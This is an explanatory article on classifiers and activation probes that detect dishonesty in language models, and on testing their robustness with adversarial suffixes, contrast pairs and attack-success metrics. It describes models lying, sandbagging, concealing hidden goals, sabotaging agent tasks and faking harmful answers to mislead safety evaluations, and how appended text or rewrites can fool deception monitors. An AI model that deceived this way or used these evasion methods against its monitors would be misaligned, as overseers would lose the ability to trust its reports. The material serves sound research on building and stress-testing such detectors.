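# Adversarial suffixes and the robustness of classifiers that detect dishonesty in language models

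## What a deception classifier measures

A deception classifier is a program that scores a language model's output for dishonesty and flags it when the score reaches a threshold. Language models can produce statements that contradict information they can be shown to have, and people who build and test them want an automatic check because nobody can read every answer. Some deception classifiers are text classifiers, which take only the words as input. Others are activation probes, which take the model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word).

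An adversarial suffix is text that someone adds to the end of a classifier's input to change its verdict. A classifier is robust to a set of changes if none of them changes a correct verdict. Both ideas assume that somebody knows the correct verdict, but the correct verdict on dishonesty is often in doubt.

### False statements and lies

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to mislead. A model that learned a wrong date from its training data and repeats it has made a false statement without lying. If the same model gives a different date in order to mislead, it has lied, even if that date happens to be correct.

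*The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes inaccuracy from lying. A model is inaccurate when what it believes is false. It lies when it states something that differs from what it believes so that someone will accept the statement. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure tended to fall (−0.60). A test of factual accuracy is therefore a poor measure of lying.

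Researchers disagree about whether the definition of deception should require intent to mislead. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, want classifiers to detect strategic deception, which they define as systematically trying to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. They argue that few test examples clearly qualify. If developers fine-tune a model (train it further) to answer wrongly whenever the user's name is Alice, the model has probably learned a fixed response and may not be trying to make Alice believe anything. A model playing a dishonest character on request may only be following the instruction. A prompt can also change what the model believes, in which case its wrong answer is sincere.

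Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, target knowing falsehoods, which are statements that the model believes to be false, regardless of its intent. Their definition leaves out true statements that mislead, so it doesn't cover a model that deceives by carefully selecting facts.

### Inferring what a model believes

Dropping intent still leaves B, which nobody can observe directly. Hollinsworth and colleagues accept three kinds of ground for saying that a model believes something:

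- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a tool that the model has just called.
- The model asserts it once the researcher removes whatever pressure or incentive favoured the opposite answer.
- The model did well in training that it could only have done well in by absorbing the fact.

When the evidence is in the conversation, the transcript alone is enough to determine whether a statement is a lie. Otherwise, the same words can be a lie from one model and honest from another. In one experiment, two models denied having a particular hidden goal, but only one was telling the truth. With the models' reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, which gave a text classifier no basis for telling them apart. A probe on the activations flagged 94% of the lies and 3% of the honest denials.

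The MASK benchmark establishes what a model believes by questioning it without pressure. Ren and colleagues ask about a fact three times in neutral terms, add two indirect yes-or-no questions, and record "no belief" if the replies conflict. A second language model extracts the value each reply asserts, and a program compares the values. On 150 examples that people also labelled by hand, the automatic labels matched theirs 86.4% of the time, so roughly one label in seven was open to dispute before any classifier was run.

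To test a deception classifier on role-play, researchers must decide whether a falsehood told in character counts as a lie. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked models to play flat-earthers, phrenologists and other characters who reject established facts. They count an answer as a lie if it contradicts what the same model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it fits the character, because the user receives the same wrong content either way. Someone who holds that an actor does not lie would not label those answers as lies.

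A further problem is that models trained to lie may not actually be lying. A model trained to claim that the sky is green lies only if it still believes otherwise. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) surveyed seven families of such models and found limited evidence that they held the beliefs they were supposedly contradicting. They also point out that proving a model believes the opposite of its statement is itself a form of lie detection, so test sets can contain only lies that some method already exposes.

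### Kinds of classifier

The simplest text classifier counts words. It weights each word by how often it occurs in the answer and how rare it is elsewhere, and a logistic regression turns the weighted counts into a probability that the answer is dishonest. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) compared this kind of classifier with activation probes on answers from four sizes of Google's Gemma 3 model. For the two largest sizes, the word-count classifier more often than not rated an honest answer as more suspicious than a dishonest one, while the probes separated the same answers almost perfectly.

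A fine-tuned encoder is a small language model that turns a whole text into one list of numbers, with a final layer that developers train on labelled examples. Unlike a word count, it can use word order and context, but its only input is still the text. The nearest published evidence concerns fine-tuned language models that detect harmful content. In *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025), researchers told more than 80 models to write answers that looked harmful but were deliberately useless. Specialised detectors scored many of these answers as genuinely harmful, and more capable models produced more convincing fakes. Detecting harm is a different task from detecting deception, but a text classifier for lies has the same limitation when recognising a falsehood requires knowledge it lacks.

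A third option is to ask another language model to grade the transcript. Cooney and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro grade each answer from 0 to 10 for lying, and they flagged grades of 8 and above. This judge also received the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. On models trained to lie, its balanced accuracy (the average of the share of lies flagged and the share of honest answers passed) was 0.82. Three other classifiers scored between 0.50 and 0.65. The comparison favours the judge, because the researchers kept only lies where the chain of thought revealed the model's belief.

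An activation probe is usually linear. For each token, it takes the activation vector *h* from one layer of the network and computes *w*·*h* + *b*, with weights *w* and a constant *b* learned in training. A pooling rule, such as taking the mean, combines the token scores into one score for the answer. This takes very little extra computation because the model has already produced *h*. The probe requires access to the model's internals, which outsiders do not have for closed models.

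### Training a probe on contrastive instruction pairs

In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) trained the probes that most later work starts from. Their main training set consists of contrastive instruction pairs, which present the same task once with an instruction to be honest and once with an instruction to deceive.

*One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of the procedure. One prompt tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". After each prompt, the researchers insert the same sentence, "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as if the model had written it. They record the activations at every token of the sentence except the last five, stopping around "The blue whale is the",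 before the sentence becomes true or false. A logistic regression then finds the weights on these activations that best predict which prompt preceded the sentence.

Since the sentence is identical in both halves, its wording cannot separate the two classes. Only the effect of the instruction on the activations can. The label is the instruction too, and the model need not have lied at all. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) gives the rate at which such a label agrees with actual lying when a model writes its own answers, with both instructions equally common:

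agreement = ½ [(1 − *d*ₕ) + *d*_d]

Here *d*ₕ is the rate at which the model lies under the honest instruction, and *d*_d is the rate under the deceptive one. In Kumar's data, the model answered correctly 29–41% of the time when it was told to lie. If it never lied under the honest instruction, about 80 to 86% of the labels were correct.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tried two other training sets, which von Klinski and colleagues describe. One consists of short role-play scenarios that give a character a reason either to be truthful or to deceive somebody. The other is a single question, "Are you being deceptive?", with the answers "Yes" and "No". With this second set, the probe's direction is the difference between the activation vectors for the two answers. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used the opposite sign from the intuitive one because it worked better in their tests.

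### Thresholds, recall and AUROC

Someone has to choose the threshold, no matter what produces the score. Recall is the share of dishonest answers that the classifier flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of honest answers flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. The table gives invented scores for 100 honest and 100 dishonest answers, and its last two columns are calculated with the threshold at the bottom of each row's range.

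| Score | Honest answers | Dishonest answers | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and above | 1 | 30 | 30% | 1% |
| 0.7 to under 0.9 | 4 | 55 | 85% | 5% |
| 0.5 to under 0.7 | 15 | 12 | 97% | 20% |
| under 0.5 | 80 | 3 | 100% | 100% |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) needs no threshold. It is the probability that a random dishonest answer scores above a random honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 200 answers in the table form 10,000 pairs of one dishonest and one honest answer. The dishonest answer falls in a higher row in 9,155 pairs. In another 670 pairs, both answers fall in the same row, and each of these pairs counts as half. The AUROC is (9,155 + 335) / 10,000, or about 0.95.

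A strict threshold matters because dishonest answers are likely to be rare in ordinary use. Suppose a service produces 100,000 answers, of which 100 are lies. At a threshold of 0.7, the classifier catches 85 lies but also flags 4,995 honest answers. Raising the threshold to 0.9 reduces the false alarms to 999, or 1% of honest answers, but the classifier then misses 70 of the 100 lies.

Cooney and colleagues ran into this problem with their version of the instruction-pair probe. On models trained to lie, its median AUROC was 0.75, but its median balanced accuracy was only 0.52. They had set the threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat answers. If the false-positive rate was also 1% on the test questions, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 corresponds to a recall of about 5%.

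### Results of the 2025 probes

The original test settings were much richer than the training sentences. They included a simulated trader concealing insider trading, a model deliberately underperforming on safety evaluations (sandbagging), and role-playing scenarios. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the instruction-pair probe scored AUROCs above 0.96 on settings such as sandbagging and insider trading. Kumar cites an AUROC of 0.999 on Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta.

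The paper also reported a recall of at least 96% at a false-positive rate of 1%, but Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this only by copying what looks like a mistake in the released code. The method as described averages the token scores within each answer, then sets the threshold so that 1% of ordinary answers exceed it. The code instead pooled the tokens of all the answers and took the 99th percentile of their scores. Correcting the calibration lowered recall on the role-playing set from 96% to 73.2%. The correction changes only the threshold, so it does not affect the AUROC.

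Results on other data vary widely. Natarajan and colleagues trained the same kind of probe on a smaller model, Gemma 2 9B, and tested it on ten datasets, where its mean AUROC was 0.689. It scored 0.984 on a game that rewards convincing lies, 0.518 on sandbagging and 0.374, worse than chance, on the part of MASK that concerns well-known facts. The change of model may explain part of the gap to the original figures, but it cannot explain the results of von Klinski and colleagues on Llama 3.3 70B. The instruction-pair probe scored 0.862 on their role-play data but 0.438 once the true and false answers both followed the same character prompt. Scores that fall below chance when the data changes raise doubts about what the probe detects.

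### How researchers use probes in 2026

The most demanding use so far is monitoring agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on about 153,000 labelled transcripts and tested them on agents that had an ordinary task and, in some runs, an instruction to pursue a hidden second one. After each tool call they inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". Their best probes were small nonlinear networks that combine many layers and tokens. On SHADE-Arena, a benchmark of such sabotage tasks, the best AUROC was 0.987, against 0.977 for the strongest language-model monitor given the agent's actions but not its reasoning. That difference is small, but the monitors cost orders of magnitude more to run.

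Researchers also use probes to check other evaluations. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* reports that, in the experiments with fake harmful answers, instruction-pair probes flagged over 99% of the fakes from three models and under 5% of answers to ordinary requests. The models in these experiments were instructed to be dishonest, much as in the probes' training data.

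Cooney and colleagues consider it plausible that a probe could serve as one weak signal among several when auditing whether a model conceals a goal. But they think the methods they tested are far from supporting a claim such as "this model does not believe it has goal G" with 95% confidence.

Researchers have also used lie detectors during training, to flag dishonest answers while a model learns from preferences between responses. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that the detector's AUROC was between 0.90 and 1.00 when the model was instructed to deceive, but between 0.53 and 0.72 when deception arose without an instruction.

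## What makes an adversarial pair valid

An adversarial pair consists of an original item and a changed version with the same true label. Researchers build such pairs to find out whether the change alters a classifier's verdict. Let *x* be the original, *x′* the changed version and *f* the classifier. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, write O(*x*) for the true label, as if an oracle supplied it. The pair is valid if O(*x′*) = O(*x*). It defeats the classifier if *f* is also right about the original and wrong about the changed version:

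*f*(*x*) = O(*x*) and *f*(*x′*) ≠ O(*x′*)

Without the condition on *x*, a tester would blame the change for errors that the classifier makes anyway. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) adds constraints on the change itself. Depending on the purpose, the change may have to preserve the meaning and the grammar, alter few characters, or avoid making a reader suspicious. The main reason to preserve the meaning is to keep the true label the same.

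### Three kinds of pair on one question

Suppose a user asks a model for the capital of Australia. The model has learned that the capital is Canberra, and it outputs "Sydney" only when answering deceptively.

| Kind of pair | First item | Second item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial pair | "The capital is Sydney." | "The capital is Sydney. Happy to help with anything else!" | Dishonest, dishonest |
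| Contrast pair | "The capital is Sydney." | "The capital is Canberra." | Dishonest, honest |
| Contrastive instruction pair | "The capital is Canberra," after an instruction to be honest | The same sentence, after an instruction to deceive | Honest, dishonest (taken from the instruction) |

A classifier should give the same verdict on both halves of an adversarial pair and different verdicts on the halves of a contrast pair. Researchers use contrastive instruction pairs to train probes. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* uses 306 of them, including one in which the statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris appears under both instructions.

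The instruction mostly determines what a probe learns from such pairs. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, facts, layers and token selections. The wording of the instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, and the choice of facts for 2.5%. A probe can therefore separate its training pairs perfectly and still fail on an adversarial or contrast pair, where the instruction may be the same in both halves.

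### Whether the label survives the change

Researchers who work on images usually assume that a small enough change to the pixels leaves the true label unchanged. This assumption is not safe for text, because changing one word of a paragraph can drastically alter its meaning, as Jia and Liang (2017) point out in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*. Most researchers who work on text therefore try to preserve the meaning and assume that this also preserves the label.

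Preserving a passage's meaning is an imperfect substitute for preserving its correct label. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that sorts passages into Modern and Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but can change the correct label. With deception, it is easy to change the meaning and keep the label. For example, a deceptive answer can still be a lie after "Sydney" is replaced with "Melbourne".

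*How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (2023) defines validity by human judgement. If people classify the changed texts less accurately than the originals, many of the changes have probably altered the class. This test works when readers can recognise the property, such as whether a film review is favourable, but they are much worse at recognising dishonesty. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average person relying on intuition detects lies barely above chance. A tester of deception classifiers therefore has to establish the original label from evidence about what the model believes, and then argue that the added text does not change that label.

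### Four suffixes on a false answer

Take the answer "The capital of Australia is Sydney" from the same model, and label it dishonest.

A suffix of random dictionary words asserts nothing, so the false claim stands and the pair is valid. Jia and Liang used additions of this kind against reading-comprehension systems, which answer questions about a paragraph. An automated search chose ten words to append without checking whether they contradicted the correct answer, but in practice the results were gibberish that could not contradict anything.

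Enough gibberish could leave a reader unsure what an answer asserts. Such an answer would belong in the separate class that Tramèr and colleagues reserve for inputs with no proper label. Whether gibberish is a realistic attack depends on who reads it. *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, by Tonni, Faustini and Dras, contrasts posts that only have to get past an offensive-content filter with phishing emails, which must also look plausible to the recipient. A lie is like the phishing email because it fails if the odd ending makes the user doubt the answer, so gibberish is a more realistic attack if the user never sees it.

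A polite closing such as "Happy to help with anything else!" is the safest suffix because it looks natural and contains no claim about Australia. Other routine closings can change whether an answer is honest. Adding "I have double-checked this" leaves a false answer dishonest, but it makes a true answer partly dishonest if the model checked nothing. A suffix that forms a valid pair with a dishonest original therefore may not form one with an honest original.

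A hedge is harder to label. If the suffix is "though I may be wrong about this", the model still presents Sydney as its best answer while believing the answer is Canberra, and it now misstates its own confidence as well. Under most definitions, this would still be deceptive. If the hedge instead changes the claim to "at least, that is what many people think", the resulting statement may be true. It could still be deceptive if deception means attempting to cause a false belief, but it would no longer count under the definition of Hollinsworth and colleagues, which covers only knowing falsehoods. The tester needs a written rule for such cases before seeing any verdicts, or they may adjust the rule to match the classifier's verdicts.

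The last suffix is a retraction: "That was wrong; the answer is Canberra." A user who reads to the end now has the correct answer, and the model has stated what it believes. If the label applies to the whole answer, it has arguably changed from dishonest to honest. A classifier that stops flagging the answer is then right, and one that still flags it may be wrong. If the test is scored as though every suffix preserves the label, the first classifier will be marked wrong and the second right.

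Labelling each sentence separately gives a different result, because the first sentence was a lie when the model wrote it and remains one whatever comes later. An auditor checking whether a model ever tries to mislead has reason to label sentences, while a service trying to protect its users from false beliefs has reason to label whole answers.

Jia and Liang append a sentence to the end of a paragraph and count the result as valid only if the sentence does not contradict the correct answer to the question. For example, one of their paragraphs says that John Elway played in Super Bowl XXXIII at age 38. The added sentence gives Jeff Dean's jersey number in "Champ Bowl XXXIV", a different event, so the answer to a question about the 38-year-old quarterback does not change. The equivalent rule for a deception classifier that judges whole answers is that a suffix on a lie must not withdraw or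 correct the false claim.

### Where the suffix enters

Whether the label still applies also depends on the injection point, which is where the suffix is added. This can be the user's prompt, the finished answer, or the text that a judge model receives.

A suffix on the prompt comes before the model's answer and can change what the model says or whether it is sincere, so the original label cannot simply carry over. The model might now say "Canberra", in which case a lower dishonesty score is correct and the classifier has not been misled. It might refuse to answer. It might also say "Sydney" again but sincerely, since Smith and colleagues show that some prompts appear to change what a model believes.

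The tester has to establish the label again by repeating the questions about the model's belief with the suffix in place. To check intent separately, Smith and colleagues suggest placing the model in closely related situations, changing what it has reason to believe, and observing whether its behaviour changes accordingly. They compare this with a dog that whines at the door and then only wants to play. If it keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, it has probably learned a habit and is not trying to make the owner believe something. A new answer can form a valid pair with a dishonest original only if it still qualifies as a lie.

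A suffix added to a finished answer can change what a later reader believes, but it cannot change the intent behind the answer. If the model itself goes on to write "That was wrong; the answer is Canberra", it has corrected itself. If somebody else adds the same sentence to a stored transcript, the model has retracted nothing, and the user who received the original answer still believes the answer is Sydney. The original answer remains dishonest, and a classifier that withdraws its flag has missed a lie. A text classifier cannot tell these two cases apart, so a fair test must mark where the model's own text ends.

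A judge model reads the answer inside a longer text that also contains its grading instructions and usually the user's question. A suffix at the end of this text can leave the answer unchanged. The honesty label then carries over, because *x* and *x′* contain the same answer from the same model. The input must still show that the suffix is not part of the answer. Otherwise, the judge may reasonably treat an outsider's retraction as the model's own.

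### The trade-off between invariance and sensitivity

A classifier should not ignore all added text, as the retraction shows. Tramèr and colleagues distinguish two errors that a small change can expose: excessive sensitivity, where the classifier's verdict changes but the true label does not, and excessive invariance, where the true label changes but the verdict does not. Adversarial pairs expose only excessive sensitivity.

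The two errors trade off whenever the tester's measure of a "small" change doesn't match the true labels. Suppose the measure is the number of added words. The retraction "That was wrong; the answer is Canberra" has seven words and changes the true label, while a polite closing might have twenty and leave the label unchanged. A classifier whose verdict never changes for additions of up to twenty words handles the closing correctly but misses the retraction. If the limit is lowered to six words, the verdict can change for the retraction, but it can also change for the closing, so no length limit guarantees the right verdict in both cases.

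Tramèr and colleagues prove that finding a distance measure good enough to solve the problem is as hard as the classification task itself. The measure would have to place every item closer to all items with its own label than to any item with another label. Anyone who had such a measure could build a perfect classifier by taking one labelled example of each class and giving every new item the label of the nearer example.

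Their experiments use images of handwritten digits. One classifier came with a proof that it kept at least 87% accuracy on the test set when an attacker changed each pixel's brightness by up to 0.4, on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit to turn one digit into another, and asked people to label the results. The classifier gave the original label for 96% of the altered images but agreed with the human labels on only 63%. On 50 images that one of the researchers edited by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof was correct, but it assumed that changes within the limit never alter the digit.

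Defences against small changes also made networks perform worse on another set of images, altered so that people read them as a different digit. An undefended network agreed with the new human labels 80% of the time, while five defended networks agreed between 27% and 58% of the time.

*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) found a similar pattern in text, using classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Replacing words with synonyms was meant to preserve the label, and replacing a single word with its antonym was meant to change it. A training method that randomly swaps in synonyms reduced the success of synonym attacks on BERT, a small language model, from 37% to 11%, but the share of antonym changes that the classifier wrongly ignored rose from 57% to 63%.

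The trade-off did not always occur. Another defence in the same comparison cut the success rate of synonym attacks to 22% and left the antonym error rate at about 57%. When Chen and colleagues trained on both kinds of change, the antonym error rate fell to about 35% and synonym attacks succeeded about 26% of the time. Both rates were lower than with ordinary training, though this approach gave up some of the protection against synonym attacks. The labels are less certain than in the digit experiment, because Chen and colleagues generated the changes automatically and acknowledge that an antonym does not always change the correct answer.

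### What contrast pairs add

Contrast pairs expose excessive invariance. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to make small edits to test items, usually ones that changed the correct label. A contrast set is the group of edited items made from one original. The experts wrote their edits without looking at a model's outputs, so that the sets would not simply target one model's weaknesses. Contrast consistency is the share of sets in which a classifier gets every item right.

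Gardner and colleagues built such sets for ten datasets. On film reviews, model accuracy fell from 93.8% on the originals to 84.2% on the edited versions, with a consistency of 77.8%. On judging whether a sentence correctly describes two photographs, accuracy fell from 76.4% to 61.1%, and consistency was only 30.1%. People scored 94.3% on a sample of the original reviews and 93.9% on their edited versions, so the edited reviews were not simply harder.

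The method works because ordinary test sets often contain shortcuts. In one dataset of sentence pairs, the word "cat" almost never appears when the second sentence follows from the first, so a classifier can gain accuracy just by checking for that word. A small edit that flips the label usually leaves the shortcut in place, so a classifier that relies on it gets the edited item wrong. Deception data can have shortcuts too, which may be why the instruction-pair probe fell below chance when von Klinski and colleagues gave true and false answers the same character prompt.

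For deception, the most informative edit may be one that changes the context and leaves the answer the same. Suppose an agent reports, "I ran the tests and they all passed." In one version, the log above this sentence shows that every test passed, and in the other it shows three failures. Only the second version is a lie, but a classifier that has learned only how dishonest reports usually sound will give both the same score.

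Contrast pairs can also improve a classifier if developers train on them. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid crowd workers to revise film reviews to reverse the verdict while keeping the text coherent and changing nothing else. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews correctly classified 80% of the originals but only 51% of the revised versions, which is chance. After training on both, it scored 83.7% on the originals and 87.3% on the revised versions. Training on the same total number of unrevised reviews produced only 54.3% on the revised ones, so the extra data does not explain the gain. BERT depended less on shortcuts and scored 82.2% on the revised reviews after training on originals alone.

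However, revision leaves detectable traces. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT to tell original reviews from revised ones, and it was right 77.3% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. If every honest item in a deception test is an edited lie, a classifier could score well by recognising the editing. Testers can guard against this by also editing some honest answers into lies.

A test of a deception classifier needs both adversarial pairs and contrast pairs. A classifier that flags every answer will pass every adversarial pair built from a lie, but it will misjudge one answer in every contrast pair. If a classifier instead reverses its verdict after any edit, it will do well on contrast pairs and fail whenever someone adds a polite closing. Even good results on both are limited evidence. Either kind of pair can reveal a fault, but neither can confirm that none exists, because nobody can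 label every possible edit, as Gardner and colleagues note for contrast sets.

### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified originals whose valid changed version gets the wrong verdict:

attack success rate = (attacked originals with *f*(*x*) = O(*x*) and a valid *x′* for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ O(*x′*)) / (attacked originals with *f*(*x*) = O(*x*))

Suppose a classifier flags 85 of 100 lies. A tester adds a suffix to each of the 85, and the classifier then misses 17 of them. The attack success rate is 17/85, or 20%. Recall on all 100 lies falls from 85% to 68%, assuming the other 15 remain unflagged. Counting all 32 missed lies as successes would wrongly attribute 15 of them to the suffix, since the classifier missed those without it.

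If five of the 17 suffixes turn out to be retractions, those pairs are invalid and only 12 successes remain. The tester can count the five as failed attempts, which gives 12/85 (14%), or exclude those originals, which gives 12/80 (15%). The choice matters little here, but it can matter a lot when many changes are invalid. When Morris and colleagues tightened the requirements on meaning and grammar for one published attack, its success rate dropped from over 80% to under 20%.

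The success rate also needs to be reported separately for each true label, because a pooled rate can hide how often lies go undetected. Pfründer and colleagues had people and a language model, Llama 3.3, rewrite personal accounts to mislead a text classifier trained to separate real memories from invented stories. The classifier had labelled every original correctly. Over both labels combined, the language model succeeded 54% of the time and people 52%. But the language model succeeded with 90.6% of the lies and only 4.2% of the truthful accounts, while people succeeded with about 52% of each.

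Their denominator is also narrower than the definition requires, because they attacked only accounts that the classifier had labelled with at least 80% confidence. They did this so that every attack had to shift the classifier's confidence by a similar amount. Accounts closer to the threshold would probably have been easier to flip, so the rate over all correctly classified originals might be higher.

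The number of attempts also matters, because more attempts give an attacker more chances to succeed and can cause ordinary mistakes to be counted as successes. Pfründer and colleagues allowed up to ten rewrites of each account and showed the attacker the classifier's verdict after every one. In Jia and Liang's study, people answering the same questions scored 13.1 points lower when the researchers kept the worst result from up to five altered paragraphs, but only 3.4 points lower with one altered paragraph chosen at random. The same problem arises with a judge model whose grades vary from run to run. If the attacker gets ten tries at an answer, the tester should also have the judge grade the answer ten times without a suffix and count its errors.

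## How pair generators are built and what they have found

A pair generator is a procedure that turns labelled originals into adversarial pairs. The attack success rate depends on both the generator and the classifier. If a new generator fools a classifier 90% of the time and an older one fooled it 20% of the time, the new one may search better, or it may allow changes that the older one ruled out. Researchers have to describe the generator part by part to tell which.

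### The parts of a generator

Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *TextAttack*, divide an attack on a language system into four parts:

- The goal function decides whether an attempt has succeeded, for example because the classifier's verdict is now wrong.
- The transformation proposes changed versions of a text, for example by swapping a word for a synonym.
- The constraints reject versions that are ungrammatical or too far from the original.
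- The search method chooses which versions to try next.

One of their examples starts with the film-review line "Perfect performance by the actor". The transformation replaces "perfect" with "spotless", which satisfies the constraints, and the classifier's prediction changes from 99% positive to 100% negative.

A search that has only the classifier's verdicts or confidence scores works by trial and error. With access to the classifier's weights, it can also use gradients, which measure how the score changes with the input.

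Anyone testing a classifier also has to choose the originals, set a stopping rule for each one, check that the finished pairs are valid, and run controls to measure how often the verdict would change without an attack.

The validity check should be independent of the constraints, because a search that tries many versions tends to find invalid ones that an imperfect automatic filter misses. In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), human raters judged that 7% of a sample of altered texts kept their meaning, 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense. The generator filled gaps with words that a language model predicted from the context, and these can include antonyms of the original words. Almost all of the sample came from attacks on one classifier that its developers had trained to resist such attacks, so the share of texts that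 keep their meaning might be higher for an easier target.

Constraints can also affect a generator's success rate far more than its search method does. Morris and colleagues compared two generators that replace words with synonyms. TextFooler had a higher published success rate than GeneticAttack, but it also accepted looser synonyms. When both searches used TextFooler's constraints, GeneticAttack's search succeeded 95.0% of the time and TextFooler's 91.1%. Under stricter constraints, the rates fell to 12.0% and 10.6%. TextFooler's advantage was that it needed far fewer queries to the classifier, about 27 under the strict constraints compared with more than 4,400 for GeneticAttack.

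The TextAttack software includes 16 published attacks, 11 of which use some form of greedy search, which builds on the best change found so far. All 16 alter words or characters already in the text rather than appending a passage. A suffix test therefore needs a different transformation, though it can reuse TextAttack's other parts.

### What each kind of change preserves

Suppose someone gives a false alibi: "I left the house at nine and met my sister." The table shows four ways to change it.

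| Change | Example | What it keeps | What it puts at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word substitution | "I left the home at nine and met my sister." | Word order and most of the words | Grammar and the exact sense of the replaced word |
| Paraphrase | "At nine I set off and met up with my sister." | The main claims | Wording, length and small details |
| Change of style | "left at 9, met my sis" | The main claims | Tone, and plausibility to a reader |
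| Appended text | "I left the house at nine and met my sister. Thanks for reading." | Every original word, in order | Length, the ending and sometimes the overall message |

Word substitution often damages a text, even though it looks like the most conservative of these methods. Morris and colleagues asked people whether altered texts kept the original meaning, on a scale where 4 means "agree". TextFooler's changes averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack's 2.70. In one review, "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" became "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". Newer methods still often produce text that doesn't read naturally. *LBA* (2026) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to judge whether texts from five substitution methods read like natural language, and the best scores were 38% on film reviews and 16% on news.

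People who substituted words by hand fooled a classifier less often than an automated attack did. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification*, Mozes, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) had 43 people alter 170 film reviews one word at a time, with live feedback from a classifier that judged whether each review was favourable. They fooled it with 48.8% of the reviews, while the automated attack TextFooler fooled it with 99.4%. Other raters judged that 58% of the successful human versions still expressed the original opinion, compared with 93% of TextFooler's. Counting only versions that kept the original opinion, people succeeded with about 28% of the reviews and TextFooler with about 92%. People needed about 11 queries on average, while some automated attacks take thousands.

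TextFooler scored 93% here despite its poor rating for meaning because the raters were answering different questions. A reader can often tell that a review is favourable even when many of its details are garbled. In a deception test, raters need to check the particular claim that was false, because that claim determines whether the text is still a lie.

Paraphrase avoids many of the grammatical errors of word-by-word substitution, but it lets the rewriter drop or invent details. Tonni and colleagues describe an attack that changes the text more, by repeatedly rewriting it in different styles, and could turn a social-media post into biblical prose. They left such attacks out of their study, partly because a review in biblical language would look out of place on a review site.

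Appending text leaves the original words unchanged, so nobody has to judge whether a synonym fits. A tester can also check a short list of suffixes once instead of checking thousands of altered texts, although a suffix that withdraws the false claim can still change the correct label. Added text can be an effective attack. In Jia and Liang's tests of 16 reading-comprehension systems, one added sentence cut the average F1 score (a measure of overlap with the correct answer) from 75% to 36%.

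### Rewriting true and invented stories

Pfründer and colleagues built their generator around paraphrase. Their classifier was ModernBERT, a small encoder fine-tuned on 4,542 autobiographical stories. Some writers had described an event from their own lives, and others had invented a story from a short summary of somebody else's event. On 505 held-out stories, the classifier had 78% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.86.

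| Part | Choice in this study |
|---|---|
| Originals | 262 held-out stories that the classifier labelled correctly with confidence of 0.8 to 1.0 |
| Transformation | Free rewriting of the story, by a person or by the language model Llama 3.3 |
| Constraints | Same meaning, correct grammar, natural wording, length within 20 words of the original |
| Search | Trial and error, with the verdict and confidence shown after each attempt |
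| Stopping rule | The verdict flips, or the attacker has used ten attempts |
| Validity check | Independent raters compare the rewrite with a summary of the event |
| Control | One plain paraphrase, requested without any mention of deception |

The study began with 330 attack sequences by people and 330 by Llama, each made up of all the attempts on one story. The researchers dropped 52 of Llama's sequences because each had at least one rewrite that was more than 20 words too short. The interface enforced the length limit for the human participants, but 37 of them failed attention checks.

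The validity check removed another 70 human sequences. A separate group of 349 people rated from 1 to 5 how realistically each text followed from the event summary. Original stories averaged 3.56, Llama's rewrites 3.66 and human rewrites 3.15. The researchers discarded the lowest-rated human rewrites until there was no longer strong statistical evidence that the rest differed from the originals. That left 223 human sequences and 278 from Llama.

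This rule used average ratings, so it kept any poorly rated Llama rewrites but removed comparable human ones. The summaries are also only about three sentences long, so raters could not catch small invented details. Such details matter more in the true stories, because embellishment can make a true story partly false, while an invented story is still invented after a rewrite.

| Attacker | AUROC after attack | Recall on lies | Lies that passed as true | Truths that passed as lies |
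|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.59 | 47% | 52.7% | 52.2% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.77 | 9% | 90.6% | 4.2% |

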